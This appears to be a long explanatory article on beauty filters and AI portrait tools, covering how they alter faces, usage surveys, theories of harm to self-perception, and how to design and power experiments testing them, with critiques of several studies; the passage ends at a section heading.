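# Beauty Filters, AI Portraits and Self-Perception: Testing the Effects and Deciding How to Offer the Tools

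## What appearance-editing features do and why they may affect self-perception

An appearance-editing feature is any tool that changes how a person's own face or body looks in an image or video. The best-known kind is the beauty filter, which automatically edits a face to bring it closer to a beauty ideal, for example by smoothing the skin or narrowing the nose. Social media apps, video-call software and general-purpose chatbots all offer such edits. They interest psychologists because they alter the user's own image, whereas most older research on idealised images studied pictures of other people, such as models, celebrities and friends. It isn't obvious in advance whether seeing a better-looking copy of themselves should hurt people, please them or have very little effect.

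### What the tools change, and when

Most edits fall into four groups. Skin edits smooth texture, even out colour and erase blemishes, under-eye bags and laugh lines. Geometry edits reshape facial features, narrowing the nose and jaw and enlarging the eyes and lips. Virtual makeup adds lipstick, blush or lashes without changing the shape of the face. Body edits slim a waist or reshape a limb. One app, Retouch Me, let people add a six-pack to a photo of their bare stomach.

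Commercial filters seldom apply just one of these. For *Filtered femininity*, a master's thesis at the University of Turku, Hurme (2026) tried on 59 filters from TikTok's Beauty tab and repeatedly found the same combination: smoother and brighter skin, a slimmer face, bigger eyes and plumper lips. A small number of creators had made a disproportionate share of the filters, often from recycled templates. Hurme collected them by hand from one account in one location, so the collection is a snapshot. The filters' names tended to make heavy edits sound natural, effortless or playful, so a name is a poor guide to what a filter does. For example, a filter that adds bunny ears can also make the nose smaller.

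The tools also differ in when the edited face appears. An augmented reality (AR) filter tracks the face and changes it live on camera. An AI portrait is a new image of a person that a generative model makes from photos of them, a text prompt or both.

| Tool | When the person sees the edit | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Live AR filter | While the camera runs, before any photo exists | Skin, geometry and makeup together, plus props |
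| Video-call touch-up | Throughout the call, in the self-view window | Mostly skin |
| Retouching app | After taking a photo, often one adjustment at a time | Whatever area the user picks |
| Prompted photo editing | After typing a request in ordinary words | Any part of the picture, including parts the user never mentioned |
| AI portrait | After supplying photos, a prompt or both | Everything, since the whole image is new |

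Unlike a retouched photo, a live filter shows an edited face that blinks and turns when the user does, much as a reflection would. This may make the face easier to accept as one's own.

### How a live filter works, and how a generative edit differs

A conventional live filter runs the same short routine on every frame of video, often thirty times a second.

1. A detector finds the part of the frame that contains a face.
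2. A second model places landmarks on it. These are points at fixed spots, such as the corners of the eyes, the tip of the nose and the line of the jaw. The software joins them into a mesh of small triangles.
3. The filter moves some of the landmarks. If the jaw points shift inward, the triangles beside them shrink and take their pixels along, and the face looks slimmer.
4. The filter retextures the surface. It blurs the skin, keeps the edges of the eyes and lips sharp, and paints on any makeup so that it sticks to the mesh.
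5. The software draws the result over the original frame and starts again.

Because the warped pixels all come from the camera, the result is still based on the person's own face. A designer can list exactly what the filter does and add a slider that runs from full strength to zero. Users can also see these filters fail, as when a coffee cup raised to the mouth may hide enough facial landmarks that the real face briefly shows through. Newer filters rely more on machine learning, and Hurme describes them as fitting almost seamlessly even when the person is moving or something covers part of the face.

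A generative model instead creates new pixels to suit the prompt and the photos it receives, using what it has learned from a very large number of pictures about how faces tend to look. In the common diffusion design, the model starts from random noise, or from the user's photo with noise added, and removes the noise step by step until a plausible picture is left. This process does not guarantee a likeness, so the face in the result may not fully match the user's. A person who asks only for a new background may get back slightly different eyes, and a person who asks for a professional headshot may look younger or thinner in it without having requested either change.

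Drift is harder to assess and control than warping for someone deciding whether to offer the feature, because there is no list of changes to inspect and often no slider to turn down. Users may not know what changed either, whereas people who narrow their own nose with a retouching tool know that they did it.

### From photo booths to image models

Automatic beautifying began in Japanese arcades. Sasaki Miho, an employee of the games company Atlus, thought up the *purikura* ("print club") photo booth in 1994, and Atlus and Sega released it in 1995, mainly for girls and women. The booths printed small portraits that users could beautify and decorate. Front-facing cameras came to Japanese phones in 1999 and to the iPhone in 2010, after which selfies became much more common.

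Facetune, released by the Israeli company Lightricks in March 2013, let people do the sort of retouching on a phone that had previously taken Photoshop and some skill. It cost $3.99. In September 2015 Snapchat bought Looksery and launched live AR "lenses". The early ones were mostly silly, such as one that made users appear to vomit rainbows. Hurme dates this playful phase to roughly 2015 to 2018, after which filters turned increasingly toward conventional beauty. The term "Snapchat dysmorphia", for patients who wanted surgery to match their filtered faces, comes from the same period. Outside creators made most of the filters available, including more than two million by 2021 for the apps of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram.

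TikTok's Bold Glamour, which appeared in early 2023, marked the turn to machine-learned filters. It gave users fuller eyebrows, higher cheekbones, a smaller nose and plumper lips, and it looked convincing enough that people posted over 18 million videos with it in the first week. Meta stopped supporting filters by outside creators in January 2025, which Hurme believes shifted filter culture toward TikTok. Meanwhile, general image models reached ordinary users through chatbots. These models need no filter catalogue because they make whatever change the user describes.

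### How many people use them

Few surveys ask people directly how often they use filters. The clearest recent figures come from *Social media use and negative body image perception in Saudi Arabian women*, in which about 1,130 women answered the question. About 42% applied social media filters every time or almost every time, 31% did so sometimes, and 15% never did. Nearly three quarters of the women spent four or more hours a day on social media, and the question covered all kinds of filters. Regular use was less common in *Assessing photo-specific social media, body dissatisfaction, anxiety, and depression*, a survey of 511 people aged 16 to 25, in which about three in ten used photo filters always or often and about one in six never did.

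British figures tend to measure things related to filter use rather than use itself. Girlguiding's *Girls’ Attitudes Survey 2024* (2024), which drew on a representative sample of more than 2,500 girls and young women across the UK, found that 54% of those aged 11 to 21 wished they looked the way they do with filters, and 36% felt pressure to use them. An earlier round of the same survey, which the Irish Examiner's *Third of UK girls will not post selfies online without altering appearance* reported in 2020, came closer to measuring use: 34% would not post a photo of themselves without first using a filter or app to change how they looked. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* is one of the papers that repeat a higher figure, that about 90% of young women in the UK use a filter or edit their photos before posting. That figure combines filters with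 photo editing in general, so it may well include people who only brightened a picture.

The best figures on generative tools come from the US and are even broader, because they cover images and videos of any subject. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, found that 24% said they use AI chatbots to create or edit images or videos. Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026) put the share at about four in ten among teenagers aged 13 to 17. The share who edit their own faces this way must be smaller, but the surveys did not measure it. They also did not cover dedicated portrait apps.

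### Three proposed routes to harm

*When the AI Self Becomes the Ideal Self* (Soman, Mishra and Chakladar, 2026) reviews eight empirical studies of filters, avatars and other computer-altered images of oneself, selected from 517 screened records. It identifies three main routes to appearance anxiety: self-discrepancy, social self-comparison and self-objectification. Eight studies, many of them surveys, are not enough to establish which route matters most, but the routes are worth distinguishing because they lead to different predictions.

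Self-discrepancy is the gap between how people see themselves (the actual self) and how they would like to be (the ideal self). The psychologist E. Tory Higgins argued in 1987 that this gap produces disappointment and dissatisfaction. Ideals used to come from magazines, films and other people. A filter supplies one made from the user's own face, realistic enough to look attainable. The theory applies only if the person adopts the filtered face as an ideal. Soman and colleagues describe a habit that body-image researchers call protective filtering (no relation to the software), in which a person rejects or reinterprets threatening information about appearance. People with this habit may see a flattering picture of themselves without adopting it as an ideal.

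If this explanation is right, a strong beautifying edit should do more harm than a faint one, at least until the face stops being recognisable. Edits that don't idealise the face, such as dog ears, should do none. The measured gap between actual and ideal appearance should widen as distress increases. If the new ideal persists, the effect should outlast the session and build up with repeated use.

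Social comparison theory, which Leon Festinger set out in 1954, holds that people judge themselves against others. Comparison with someone better-looking tends to leave people less satisfied with themselves. Filters encourage such comparisons by filling social media with improved faces. They also make possible a new kind, which researchers call social self-comparison, in which people compare their actual appearance with an edited image of themselves. People can easily dismiss a comparison with a model, who has different bones and a make-up artist, but they can't dismiss a comparison with their own face for those reasons.

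So seeing their own filtered face should make people feel worse about their looks than seeing a stranger's. The effect should be strongest just after the filter goes off, when both faces are fresh in memory, and an interface that shows "before" and "after" side by side should make it worse. People who never use filters should still feel some effect from scrolling past other people's filtered faces, and turning the tool off for one person would not change that.

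Self-objectification means viewing one's own body as an outside observer would, as something to be looked at. Barbara Fredrickson and Tomi-Ann Roberts proposed in 1997 that women in particular learn to do this in cultures that treat their bodies as objects, and that the constant monitoring leads to shame and anxiety, and in some cases to disordered eating. Using a retouching app closely resembles this monitoring, since the user repeatedly zooms in, looks for a fault and fixes it.

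On this account, the harm comes mainly from time spent inspecting the face, and the edited result hardly matters. An ordinary selfie or an hour in front of a video-call self-view should therefore do some of the same harm without a filter. People should monitor their bodies more and feel more shame, whether or not the gap between their actual and ideal selves has grown, and these effects should be stronger in women and girls. If a study compares people who see themselves filtered with people who see themselves unfiltered, any harm from staring will cancel out of the result, because both groups are staring at their own faces.

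### The case for benefit

The simplest benefit is play, as when people put on a cartoon nose, laugh and send the picture to a friend. If filters help through play, those that entertain or transform should improve mood, while those that only beautify should bring no particular gain. Soman and colleagues found roughly this pattern. Harm was concentrated in idealising images, while playful or true-to-self use was associated with neutral or better outcomes. Much of this evidence comes from surveys of people who had chosen their own filters, so the pattern may partly reflect differences between the people who choose each kind.

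Filters give people more control over how they appear to others, which they have always managed with clothes, lighting and a preferred side of the face. Someone with acne can join a video call without thinking about it, and some trans women have described Facetune as a way of seeing their real selves. This control should reduce worry about being judged, mostly while the edited image is on show. People who are already anxious about their looks can also be expected to use filters more. *Appearance anxiety and appearance-management behaviors on Chinese social media* starts from this hypothesis, that anxiety at one point in time predicts filter use later. If it is correct, filter use and unhappiness would be correlated even if filters did no harm, which makes nearly every survey harder to interpret.

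The same paper makes the most direct argument for benefit, that a beauty filter narrows the gap between actual and idealised appearance. *Mirror, Mirror, Am I Beautiful?*, a study of Chinese young people, raises the opposite possibility, that a stream of optimised images widens it. Both use the language of self-discrepancy, and their disagreement depends on how people regard the edited picture. The gap narrows if they count the picture as part of how they actually appear, because friends and strangers mostly see them through it. It widens if they treat the picture as how they ought to look, since their ideal moves further away while their actual appearance stays the same.

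The same person may feel relief while a filter is on and disappointment when it comes off a few minutes later. A study that measures only one of those moments would find only one of the effects. Researchers can also miss a benefit if they never ask about it. None of the eight studies in the review by Soman and colleagues measured body appreciation (acceptance of and respect for one's own body), which is only moderately related to body dissatisfaction and needs its own questionnaire.

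## How to test whether a feature changes how people see themselves

An experiment can show whether an appearance-editing feature leaves people relieved, disappointed or feeling about the same. Running one involves five steps: measuring what the edit does to a face, choosing what to ask people, choosing a comparison, deciding when to ask, and recruiting enough people. Measuring the edit comes first because the other choices depend on it. A filter that barely changes a face will probably have a small effect on the person using it, and detecting a small effect takes hundreds of participants.

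### Step 1: Measure the edit

The basic method is to photograph the same people with the feature off and on, keeping pose, distance and lighting the same, and to measure the face in each photo with landmark software. Ratios are safer than raw distances because a ratio such as nose width divided by the distance between the pupils stays about the same when someone leans toward the camera. Taking two unedited photos of each person shows how much the measurements vary without the filter. If jaw width differs by 4% between those two, a 3% change with the filter on can't be attributed to the filter.

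*Researchers have decoded TikTok's viral Bold Glamour filter* (Petrova, 2025) describes how John Toms and colleagues measured the filter's effects for a plastic-surgery journal. They took one unfiltered and one filtered image of each of 10 women. Software mapped nearly a thousand points on each face, and the researchers inspected skin and makeup by eye. Many of the structural changes were less than 10%, but the upper lip grew 25% taller on average and the lower lip 16%. The nose narrowed at the tip and base, and its tip turned upward. Wrinkles, smile lines and the hollows under the eyes faded, and the eyebrows became thicker and darker.

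Measuring how a filter changes the face is worthwhile because its reputation can be misleading. Most of the TikTok beauty filters that Hurme catalogued slim the face, but Bold Glamour, contrary to its reputation, tended to widen the jaw and heighten the forehead.

Ten faces are enough to establish that a filter thickens lips, because the software does roughly the same thing to everyone. They can't show how it changes the faces of men or people unlike the women in the sample. Toms and colleagues also used a smartphone instead of a studio camera, so changes of a few percent are uncertain.

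Landmarks do not capture colour, which needs its own measurement. Researchers often use the CIELAB colour system, in which L* runs from 0 (black) to 100 (white) and b* runs from blue to yellow. From these they calculate the individual typology angle, a standard index of skin tone:

ITA = arctan((L* − 50) / b*)

A higher angle means lighter skin. If a cheek has an L* of 60 and a b* of 15, its angle is about 34 degrees. A filter that raises L* to 65 without changing b* increases the angle to 45 degrees.

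*IrisMix* (2026), a paper on makeup editing, uses this index to catch an unwanted side effect. The image editor it used to remove makeup from photos could also lighten the skin, including the neck, despite instructions asking for natural bare skin and unchanged lighting. *IrisMix* rejected pictures whose skin tone had shifted too far, with stricter limits for darker skin, and checked whether the face had drifted away from the neck in lightness. Anyone testing a generative tool can copy these checks. It makes sense to run each photo several times, since the output varies, and to include a request unrelated to the face, such as a new background, where any change to the face would be unintended.

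Face-recognition software can give a rough single score for how much a filter has changed a person's face. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports that recognition suffers mostly when a filter alters the shape of the face. The five Instagram filters that reduced recognition most all reshaped the face drastically, while the five that reduced it least might change colour tones but barely altered its shape. A good recognition score therefore doesn't rule out heavy smoothing or lightening.

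#### Ask strangers

Distances and angles can't establish that an edit makes a face more attractive, so the next step is to collect ratings from people who don't know anyone in the photos. Gulati, Martínez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran the largest study of this kind, *What is beautiful is still good*. They put 462 portraits from two research collections through a common filter in a popular selfie-editing app, then had 2,748 people rate the results on a 7-point scale. Each person rated ten faces, five of them filtered. Nobody saw both versions of the same face, because comparing them would soon have given away what the study was about. Nobody knew that a filter was involved.

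The filter raised attractiveness ratings by a median of 1 point. No face's rating fell, and only 18 of the 462 stayed the same. The share of faces scoring 5 or more rose from about 17% to about 75%. The faces rated lowest before filtering gained the most. Part of that pattern would appear in any such data, because a face rated near the top has little room to rise and a face that scored low by chance will tend to score higher the second time. But the variance of the ratings also fell, from 0.83 to 0.60, so the filter probably did reduce some of the differences in attractiveness between faces.

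The filter's effects varied by gender and age. Women gained 1.53 points on average and men gained 1.34. People looked almost six years younger overall, and middle-aged people looked about eleven years younger. Femininity ratings rose by 0.98 for women and 0.35 for men, and some men may not have wanted that increase.

Ratings of intelligence, trustworthiness, sociability and happiness also rose. But raters judged women more attractive and less intelligent than men. In a plain-language account of the study for the Royal Society, Gulati and Oliver write that the gap in intelligence scores was wider among the filtered faces. In the full paper, the researchers conclude that men saw women as less intelligent after filtering than before. This conclusion is less secure than the attractiveness result because it comes from models fitted separately to filtered and unfiltered faces, using rescaled ratings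 that the researchers say are unsuitable for direct before-and-after comparison.

These are all judgements by strangers, so they can't show how the people in the photos would have felt. Most of the raters were white people living in Britain or the United States, and their average age was 46. A company that wants to know how its filter looks to 20-year-olds in Jakarta needs raters from that group.

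#### Check for a European template

Critics have long complained that beauty filters push everyone toward European features. In *Racial Bias in the Beautyverse*, Riccio and Oliver (2022) tested this with two programs that guess a person's race from a photo. They applied popular Instagram filters to 5,000 faces from each of seven racial groups and compared the programs' scores for the label "White" before and after. The score rose for every group with both programs. With the first, it rose from 27.7 to 35.4 for Middle Eastern faces and from 4.4 to 7.2 for Black faces. Some increases were tiny, such as the second program's change from 27.0 to 27.7 for Southeast Asian faces.

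Race classifiers are crude. The second program already labelled many non-white faces as white in the original photos, and Riccio and Oliver could not tell which features caused the shift. Filters also remove fine detail, which may make the software misclassify faces. Anyone who repeats the test should include copies of the photos that have only been blurred, to see how much of the shift comes from lost detail.

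Human raters in Gulati and colleagues' study, however, made slightly fewer mistakes about people's ethnicity after filtering (about 4 percentage points), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the filter made everyone look white. But their study used a different filter and better photos. The researchers also found that ethnicity made no difference to attractiveness, but they had asked raters to judge each person against others of the same race and gender, which would tend to hide any difference between ethnic groups.

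Practical Dermatology's *AI Beauty Tools May Favor Narrower Facial Aesthetic Standards* (2026) reports on a brief review that suggests independent generative AI models may be converging on a narrow and often Westernised face. The evidence justifies checking any new filter on a wide range of faces, but is too limited to assume what those checks will find.

### Step 2: Choose what to ask

A ten-minute session with a filter is unlikely to change how people generally feel about themselves, so a short experiment needs state measures, which record how people feel at that moment. Trait measures, which record how people generally feel, suit studies that last weeks or months. They are also useful at the start of a short experiment for finding out whether people with low self-esteem react differently.

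| What it measures | Sample item or topic | Scoring | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| State self-esteem about appearance (State Self-Esteem Scale) | "I am pleased with my appearance right now" | Six items from 1 to 5, total 6 to 30 | One session |
| State body image (Body Image States Scale) | Satisfaction with one's physical appearance at this moment | Six items from 1 to 9, averaged | One session |
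| Body appreciation (Body Appreciation Scale-2) | "I respect my body" | Ten items from 1 to 5, averaged | Weeks or months, though a state version exists |
| Dysmorphic symptoms (Dysmorphic Concern Questionnaire) | Worry about appearance, relative to other people | Seven items from 0 to 3, total 0 to 21 | Weeks or months, and describing who took part |
| Attitude to surgery (Acceptance of Cosmetic Surgery Scale) | "I have sometimes thought about having cosmetic surgery" | Fifteen items from 1 to 7, averaged | Weeks or months |

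Some items are worded negatively, so the researcher has to reverse their scores before adding them up. "I feel unattractive" is one of the six appearance items in the first scale. A person who answers 2 gets 6 − 2 = 4 points, so that a higher total always means higher self-esteem. The full scale has 20 items and also covers social and performance self-esteem, with statements such as "I feel confident that I understand things". Filters have no obvious bearing on these other kinds of self-esteem. Theuvenet (2026) sensibly made the appearance items the main outcome in *The effects of real-time Augmented Reality Filters on self-esteem*, a master's thesis at Leiden University.

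Naming one main outcome in advance matters because a researcher who tests several and reports whichever changed will often report noise. If the feature has no effect, a statistical test at the usual 5% level still has a 5% chance of a false alarm. With five independent outcomes, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

Scores on the dysmorphic questionnaire also need careful interpretation. Cazzato, Ellis and Makris (2024), in *‘Magic cosmetic fillers’*, gave it to 30 young women who reported no psychiatric history. The women's average score was 10.3, above the 9 that usually counts as a sign of clinical concern. The questionnaire can identify people who may need a proper assessment, but it cannot diagnose body dysmorphic disorder.

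#### Tasks in which people pick out their own face

Questionnaires depend on what people are willing and able to report. Perceptual tasks partly avoid this limit by asking people to recognise themselves. Cazzato and colleagues blended each participant's photo with photos of six women who had had lip or cheek fillers, in steps of 20%, and briefly showed her the blends one at a time. She pressed one button for "me" and another for "the other woman". The researchers used her answers to estimate the blend at which she would press each button half the time. If that blend contains 60% of the other woman's face, the participant accepts quite a lot of someone else's face as her own.

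To test a filter, a researcher can blend people's unedited photos with their filtered ones in different proportions and ask them to find the unedited face. The score is the percentage of filter in the face they choose. Even people who have never used the filter will seldom score zero, because people tend to see themselves flatteringly. Cazzato and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Epley and Whitchurch in which people more readily mistook a beautified picture of themselves for the real one. An effect of the filter would therefore appear as a higher score in the filter group than in the comparison group.

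Such a difference could still come from people getting used to how filtered images look. In *Face adaptation to artificial filter characteristics*, Buerling, Mueller and colleagues (2026) showed people strongly blurred or sharpened photos of celebrities, then asked them to pick the original from two versions. People tended to choose the version closer to what they had just seen. This also happened when the earlier faces were upside down, and the effect carried over from one celebrity to another. Buerling and colleagues conclude that the visual system had adjusted to the texture in general, and they found no substantial sign that memory for particular faces had changed. People who pick a smoothed version of themselves straight after using a filter may likewise have got used to smoothness, without any change in how they think of themselves.

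### Step 3: Choose a comparison

The cheapest study is a survey that asks people how often they use filters and how they feel about their looks, but it can't show whether filters make people dissatisfied or dissatisfied people choose filters. Theuvenet cites some evidence for the second possibility from Yim and Park, who found in 2019 that people who were unhappy with their bodies responded more favorably to virtual try-on tools.

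Something else may also cause both filter use and dissatisfaction. Gulati and colleagues asked their raters about their own habits, and those who used filters tended to post more often and to be younger. Either could be related to dissatisfaction for reasons unrelated to filters. Statistical adjustment accounts only for causes the researcher has thought of and measured well. Repeating the survey a year later shows which came first, but people who are about to become unhappier may already differ in other ways.

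Random assignment solves this problem. If a coin toss decides who gets the filter, dissatisfied people are equally likely to end up in either group, and in a large enough sample the groups will be alike on average in everything except the filter. The effect the experiment measures then depends on what the other group gets.

**No filter.** The comparison group looks at their own unedited faces on the same screen for the same length of time. Comparing the groups measures the effect of the edit as a whole. It doesn't capture any harm from staring at oneself, which the self-objectification account implies, because both groups do that. Measuring that harm requires another group with the self-view switched off.

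One comparison group uses a **colour-only filter**, which adds, say, a slight warm tint and changes nothing else. Both groups experience the novelty of using a filter and know the picture has been changed, so any difference between them comes from the beauty filter's reshaping and smoothing. The tint must not flatter anyone much, which researchers can check by having strangers rate the pictures.

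Using **another person's filtered face** as a comparison isolates the effect of the face being one's own. This separates social self-comparison, in which people compare themselves with their own edited image, from ordinary comparison with other people. The other face should be about as attractive as the participants' own filtered faces, or the results will partly reflect the difference in attractiveness.

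A study can use several of these groups. Schroeder and Behm-Morawitz, for example, used three groups in an experiment with a slimming filter. A company would probably learn the most by comparing the real filter, a colour-only filter and no filter.

Theuvenet's experiment had no unfiltered group, which makes its result hard to interpret. Women recorded a short video of themselves through one of two live filters. One enlarged the lips, narrowed the nose and face, and smoothed the skin; the other widened the nose and face and added dark circles under the eyes. Overall state self-esteem fell in both groups. The filters may have lowered it, but so may watching oneself on video or believing, as the participants did, that a stranger would watch the recording. A third group that recorded the same video without a filter would have helped to separate the effect of the filters from these other possible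 causes.

#### Keeping people from guessing

Participants who work out what a study is about may give the answers they think the researcher wants. Psychologists call this a demand effect. It is a particular risk in filter studies because many people have read that filters are bad for self-esteem. Someone who tries on a beauty filter and then gets a page of questions about her looks can easily guess the theory. Random assignment doesn't solve this problem, since only the filter group gets the hint. Giving the comparison group a filter that changes only colour helps, because both groups then have similar reason to suspect what is being tested.

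Theuvenet's cover story led participants to believe they had an audience. The invitation described a study of video calls, and participants first watched a recording by an actor posing as an earlier participant. The story gave people something else to think about, but it also added a possible cause of lower self-esteem. A milder approach is to hide the appearance items among questions about sound quality or ease of use. Whatever the method, the researcher should ask people at the end what they thought the study was about, check whether the result holds among those who guessed wrong, and then tell everyone the truth.

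### Step 4: Decide when to ask

People may like a filter while it is on and feel disappointed once it is off, so ratings from those two moments measure different effects. Which matters more depends on the product. Comfort during the call is a large part of the purpose of a video-call touch-up that someone leaves on for an hour, while most of what matters with a selfie filter used for thirty seconds happens afterwards.

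When people answer questions with the filter on, a statement like "I am pleased with my appearance right now" is ambiguous. One participant may rate the filtered face on the screen, while another rates their unfiltered face. It is better to ask about each separately.

If researchers question people after turning the filter off, they have to decide whether to leave the camera on. With the camera on, people answer while looking at their unfiltered face, when the contrast with the filtered one is sharpest. With it off, the answers show what effect remains when people can no longer see themselves. Asking again the next day shows whether any effect lasts.

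Small differences in delay can matter, at least in perceptual tasks. Buerling and colleagues found their adaptation effect 0.3 seconds and five minutes after people had seen the altered faces, but not after three seconds. This odd pattern may partly be due to chance, since each delay had its own experiment. Even so, testers should be cautious about generalising from a single delay.

Asking the same people the same questions before, during and after also has a drawback, because they remember their answers and start to see the pattern. Theuvenet tried to avoid this by sending out the first questionnaire a day ahead, but the gap ranged from about five hours to almost four days, and other things could have affected how the women felt in that time. One solution is to randomly assign half the people to answer with the filter on and half to answer after it goes off.

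These tests can't measure the effects of months of use. To do that, a researcher would have to randomly assign willing adults to have the feature or go without it for several weeks, and give them the trait questionnaires before and after. Platforms already run experiments like this to see whether a new button increases use, so they would mainly need to add consent and the questionnaires.

### Step 5: Recruit enough people

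A study needs more participants to detect a smaller effect. Researchers express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. As a rule of thumb, each group needs about 16/d² people.

The rule comes from the standard error of the difference between the two groups' averages, which is √(2/n) standard deviations when each group has n people. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the true difference, d, must be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for significance at the 5% level plus 0.84 for the 80% chance. Solving d = 2.8 × √(2/n) for n gives 15.7/d², which rounds to 16/d².

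| Effect to detect (d) | People per group | Effects still plausible if the groups come out exactly equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (large) | 25 | Up to 0.55 in either direction |
| 0.5 (medium) | 64 | Up to 0.35 |
| 0.3 | 178 | Up to 0.21 |
| 0.2 (small) | 400 | Up to 0.14 |

The last column matters most to anyone who hopes to show that a feature is harmless. A study with 25 people per group can find "no significant difference" even if the feature does medium-sized harm. With 400 per group, the same finding rules out all but very small harms. An effect of 0.2 would be hard to notice in any one person but could still matter in a feature that reaches a hundred million people.

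Buerling and colleagues planned for 45 people in three groups because earlier experiments on face adaptation had found large effects. Effects on self-esteem may be smaller, so a study that measures it may need more people. A good baseline measurement reduces the number needed. If people's scores before and after correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the first score roughly halves the sample. Detecting a difference between a filter's effects on women and men takes about four times as many people as detecting the overall effect, even when the difference is as large as that effect.

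Theuvenet's experiment had 11 participants, six with the flattering filter and five with the unflattering one. By the same arithmetic, groups of that size can reliably detect only effects of about 1.7 standard deviations or more. If the true effect were a medium 0.5 standard deviations, the experiment would have had only slightly more than a one-in-ten chance of detecting it. On the appearance items, the flattering-filter group's scores fell by 0.11 on a 4-point scale and the other group's did not change. The estimated effect was −0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.39. So the flattering filter could have been much worse for the women than the unflattering one, no different, or somewhat better.

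Randomisation is also less likely to produce comparable groups when samples are small. The group with the flattering filter began with higher self-esteem on every scale and happened to include the three oldest women and the three least active on social media. With 400 people per group, such chance differences mostly even out.

The questionnaire also caused problems. Cronbach's alpha measures how closely the answers to a scale's items vary together, and 0.7 is a common minimum. For the appearance items it was 0.75 before the video and 0.36 after. Eleven people are too few to estimate alpha precisely, but if 0.36 were the scale's true reliability, random error would shrink any observed effect to about 0.6 of its real size (the square root of 0.36). A real effect of 0.5 would then show up as 0.3, and the study would need 178 people per group instead of 64. Theuvenet had reworded the scale's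 answer options and cut them from five to four, which may have contributed to the low alpha and means the scores can't be compared with published ones. Researchers can avoid these changes with no extra work by using a validated scale as it is.

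## What happens when people see their own face filtered

Makenzie Schroeder and Elizabeth Behm-Morawitz ran the most direct experimental test of social self-comparison, published online in 2024. They asked whether seeing oneself through a slimming filter does more harm than seeing someone else through it. The idea came from a TikTok trend. According to Dolan (2025), in *Social self-comparison*, Schroeder had watched a woman use augmented reality to make her body look smaller and call the result her ideal body and a motivation to lose weight.

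### A slimming filter on oneself and on someone else

The 187 participants were American adults aged 19 to 66, mostly white women, with an average age of 36. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups, whose final sizes come from a review by Soman and colleagues. Sixty-three people used an app called Snow to apply a face-slimming filter to themselves, 79 watched a video of someone else using the same filter, and 45 applied a filter that only tinted their picture blue. Everyone then answered questions about comparing themselves with what they had seen, their body size, their wish to lose weight, how important looks were to their sense of self, and their attitudes to fat people. Schroeder told Dolan that the slimming effect was relatively subtle.

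Soman and colleagues report two results that come directly from comparing the groups. People who used the slimming filter on themselves reported more comparison than people who watched someone else use it, and they more strongly preferred the filtered image to their real appearance. The preference is not very surprising, since the alternative for one group was a blue version of the same face, and it isn't evidence of harm on its own. Gulati and colleagues found that strangers also prefer most filtered faces.

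The more worrying results depend on mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. Schroeder told KBIA (2025), a Missouri radio station, that filter users engaged in self-comparison and "from this, they had a higher desire to lose weight". The analysis multiplies two estimates. For example, if the filter raises comparison by 0.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of comparison goes with 0.4 more desire to lose weight, the indirect effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

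Random assignment supports only the first of those numbers. The second is a correlation among participants, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who already wants to lose weight has more reason to study the difference between their filtered and unfiltered faces. An indirect effect can also appear when the groups' averages hardly differ, because the filter may have another effect, such as enjoyment, that offsets it. A stronger test would randomise the comparison itself, for example by showing half of the filter users the two faces side by side.

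Comparison mediated the effects on desire for weight loss, self-objectification and anti-fat attitudes, but not the effect on the gap between people's current and ideal body size. Dysmorphic thoughts mediated all of the outcomes, mainly when the researchers compared the slimming filter with the blue tint. These thoughts fall well short of a diagnosis. *Beauty filtered selfies are more damaging than filtered photos of others* (Reynolds, 2025) quotes one of the statements used to measure them: "If I could look just the way I wish, I would be much happier". Plenty of people without a disorder would agree with that, and they might well agree more strongly just after a filter has shown them a face they prefer.

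Reynolds also reports that people who used beauty filters had 11% stronger anti-fat attitudes. This doesn't show whether the effect was large, because a percentage of a questionnaire score can't be converted into standard deviations without knowing how much the scores vary. By the method in the previous section, the group sizes gave the experiment an 80% chance of finding a difference of about 0.55 standard deviations between the slimming filter and the blue tint, or about 0.47 between using the filter and watching it. It could easily have missed smaller differences.

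The group sizes are also a reason to question the randomisation. If each participant had an equal chance of landing in each group, a split as uneven as 63, 79 and 45 would occur only about one time in a hundred. The researchers may have planned unequal groups, or more people may have dropped out of some groups than others. Soman and colleagues note that the researchers excluded people who used the wrong filter, a mistake that people in the video group couldn't make. They also found no description of the randomisation procedure and no check that the groups started out alike. If people who disliked seeing themselves on camera tended to leave, the two groups that used the app would no longer be comparable with the group that didn't.

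The difference between the groups also may not be due only to whose face people saw, because one group operated an app while the other watched a video. In addition, a single demonstration video can't match the attractiveness and age of every participant between 19 and 66. Showing some people a recording of their own filtered face, and others a recording of a similar stranger, would deal with both problems. The experiment gives reasonable evidence that trying on a slimming filter prompts people to compare themselves with the filtered image, but weaker evidence that this comparison makes them want to lose weight.

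### Virtual makeup and prior self-esteem

The same edit may affect people differently depending on how they already feel about their looks. Javornik, Marder and colleagues tested this in *Augmented self* (2021) through three laboratory experiments with an AR mirror, a tablet that shows live video of the user's face with virtual makeup on it. The standard look was foundation, mascara, eyeshadow and lipstick, and it did not narrow the nose or jaw.

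About five days before each experiment, women completed a questionnaire on appearance self-esteem, rating statements such as "I am pleased with my appearance" from 1 to 7. They came to the laboratory without makeup, believing the research was about faces and word recognition. After using either the AR mirror or the same tablet without virtual makeup, they rated how attractive they were and how attractive they would ideally like to be. The ideal–actual gap, a simple measure of self-discrepancy, was the second rating minus the first.

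#### Describing one's face in Britain

In the first experiment, 111 women at a British university described how their faces looked. Two groups did so while looking at themselves on the tablet, one with the virtual makeup and one without it. A third group had no mirror and described their faces by thinking about how they looked that day. Among women with high appearance self-esteem (at the 84th percentile of the sample), those who saw the virtual makeup had a gap 1.73 points wider than those who saw their bare faces (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 2.70). The gap was wider because they rated their actual looks 1.30 points less attractive, nearly a full standard deviation.

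Women with low appearance self-esteem (at the 16th percentile) showed no clear change. The analysis found that women with extremely low scores rated themselves more attractive after seeing the makeup, but only four women (5% of the sample) scored that low.

#### A casual look in Norway

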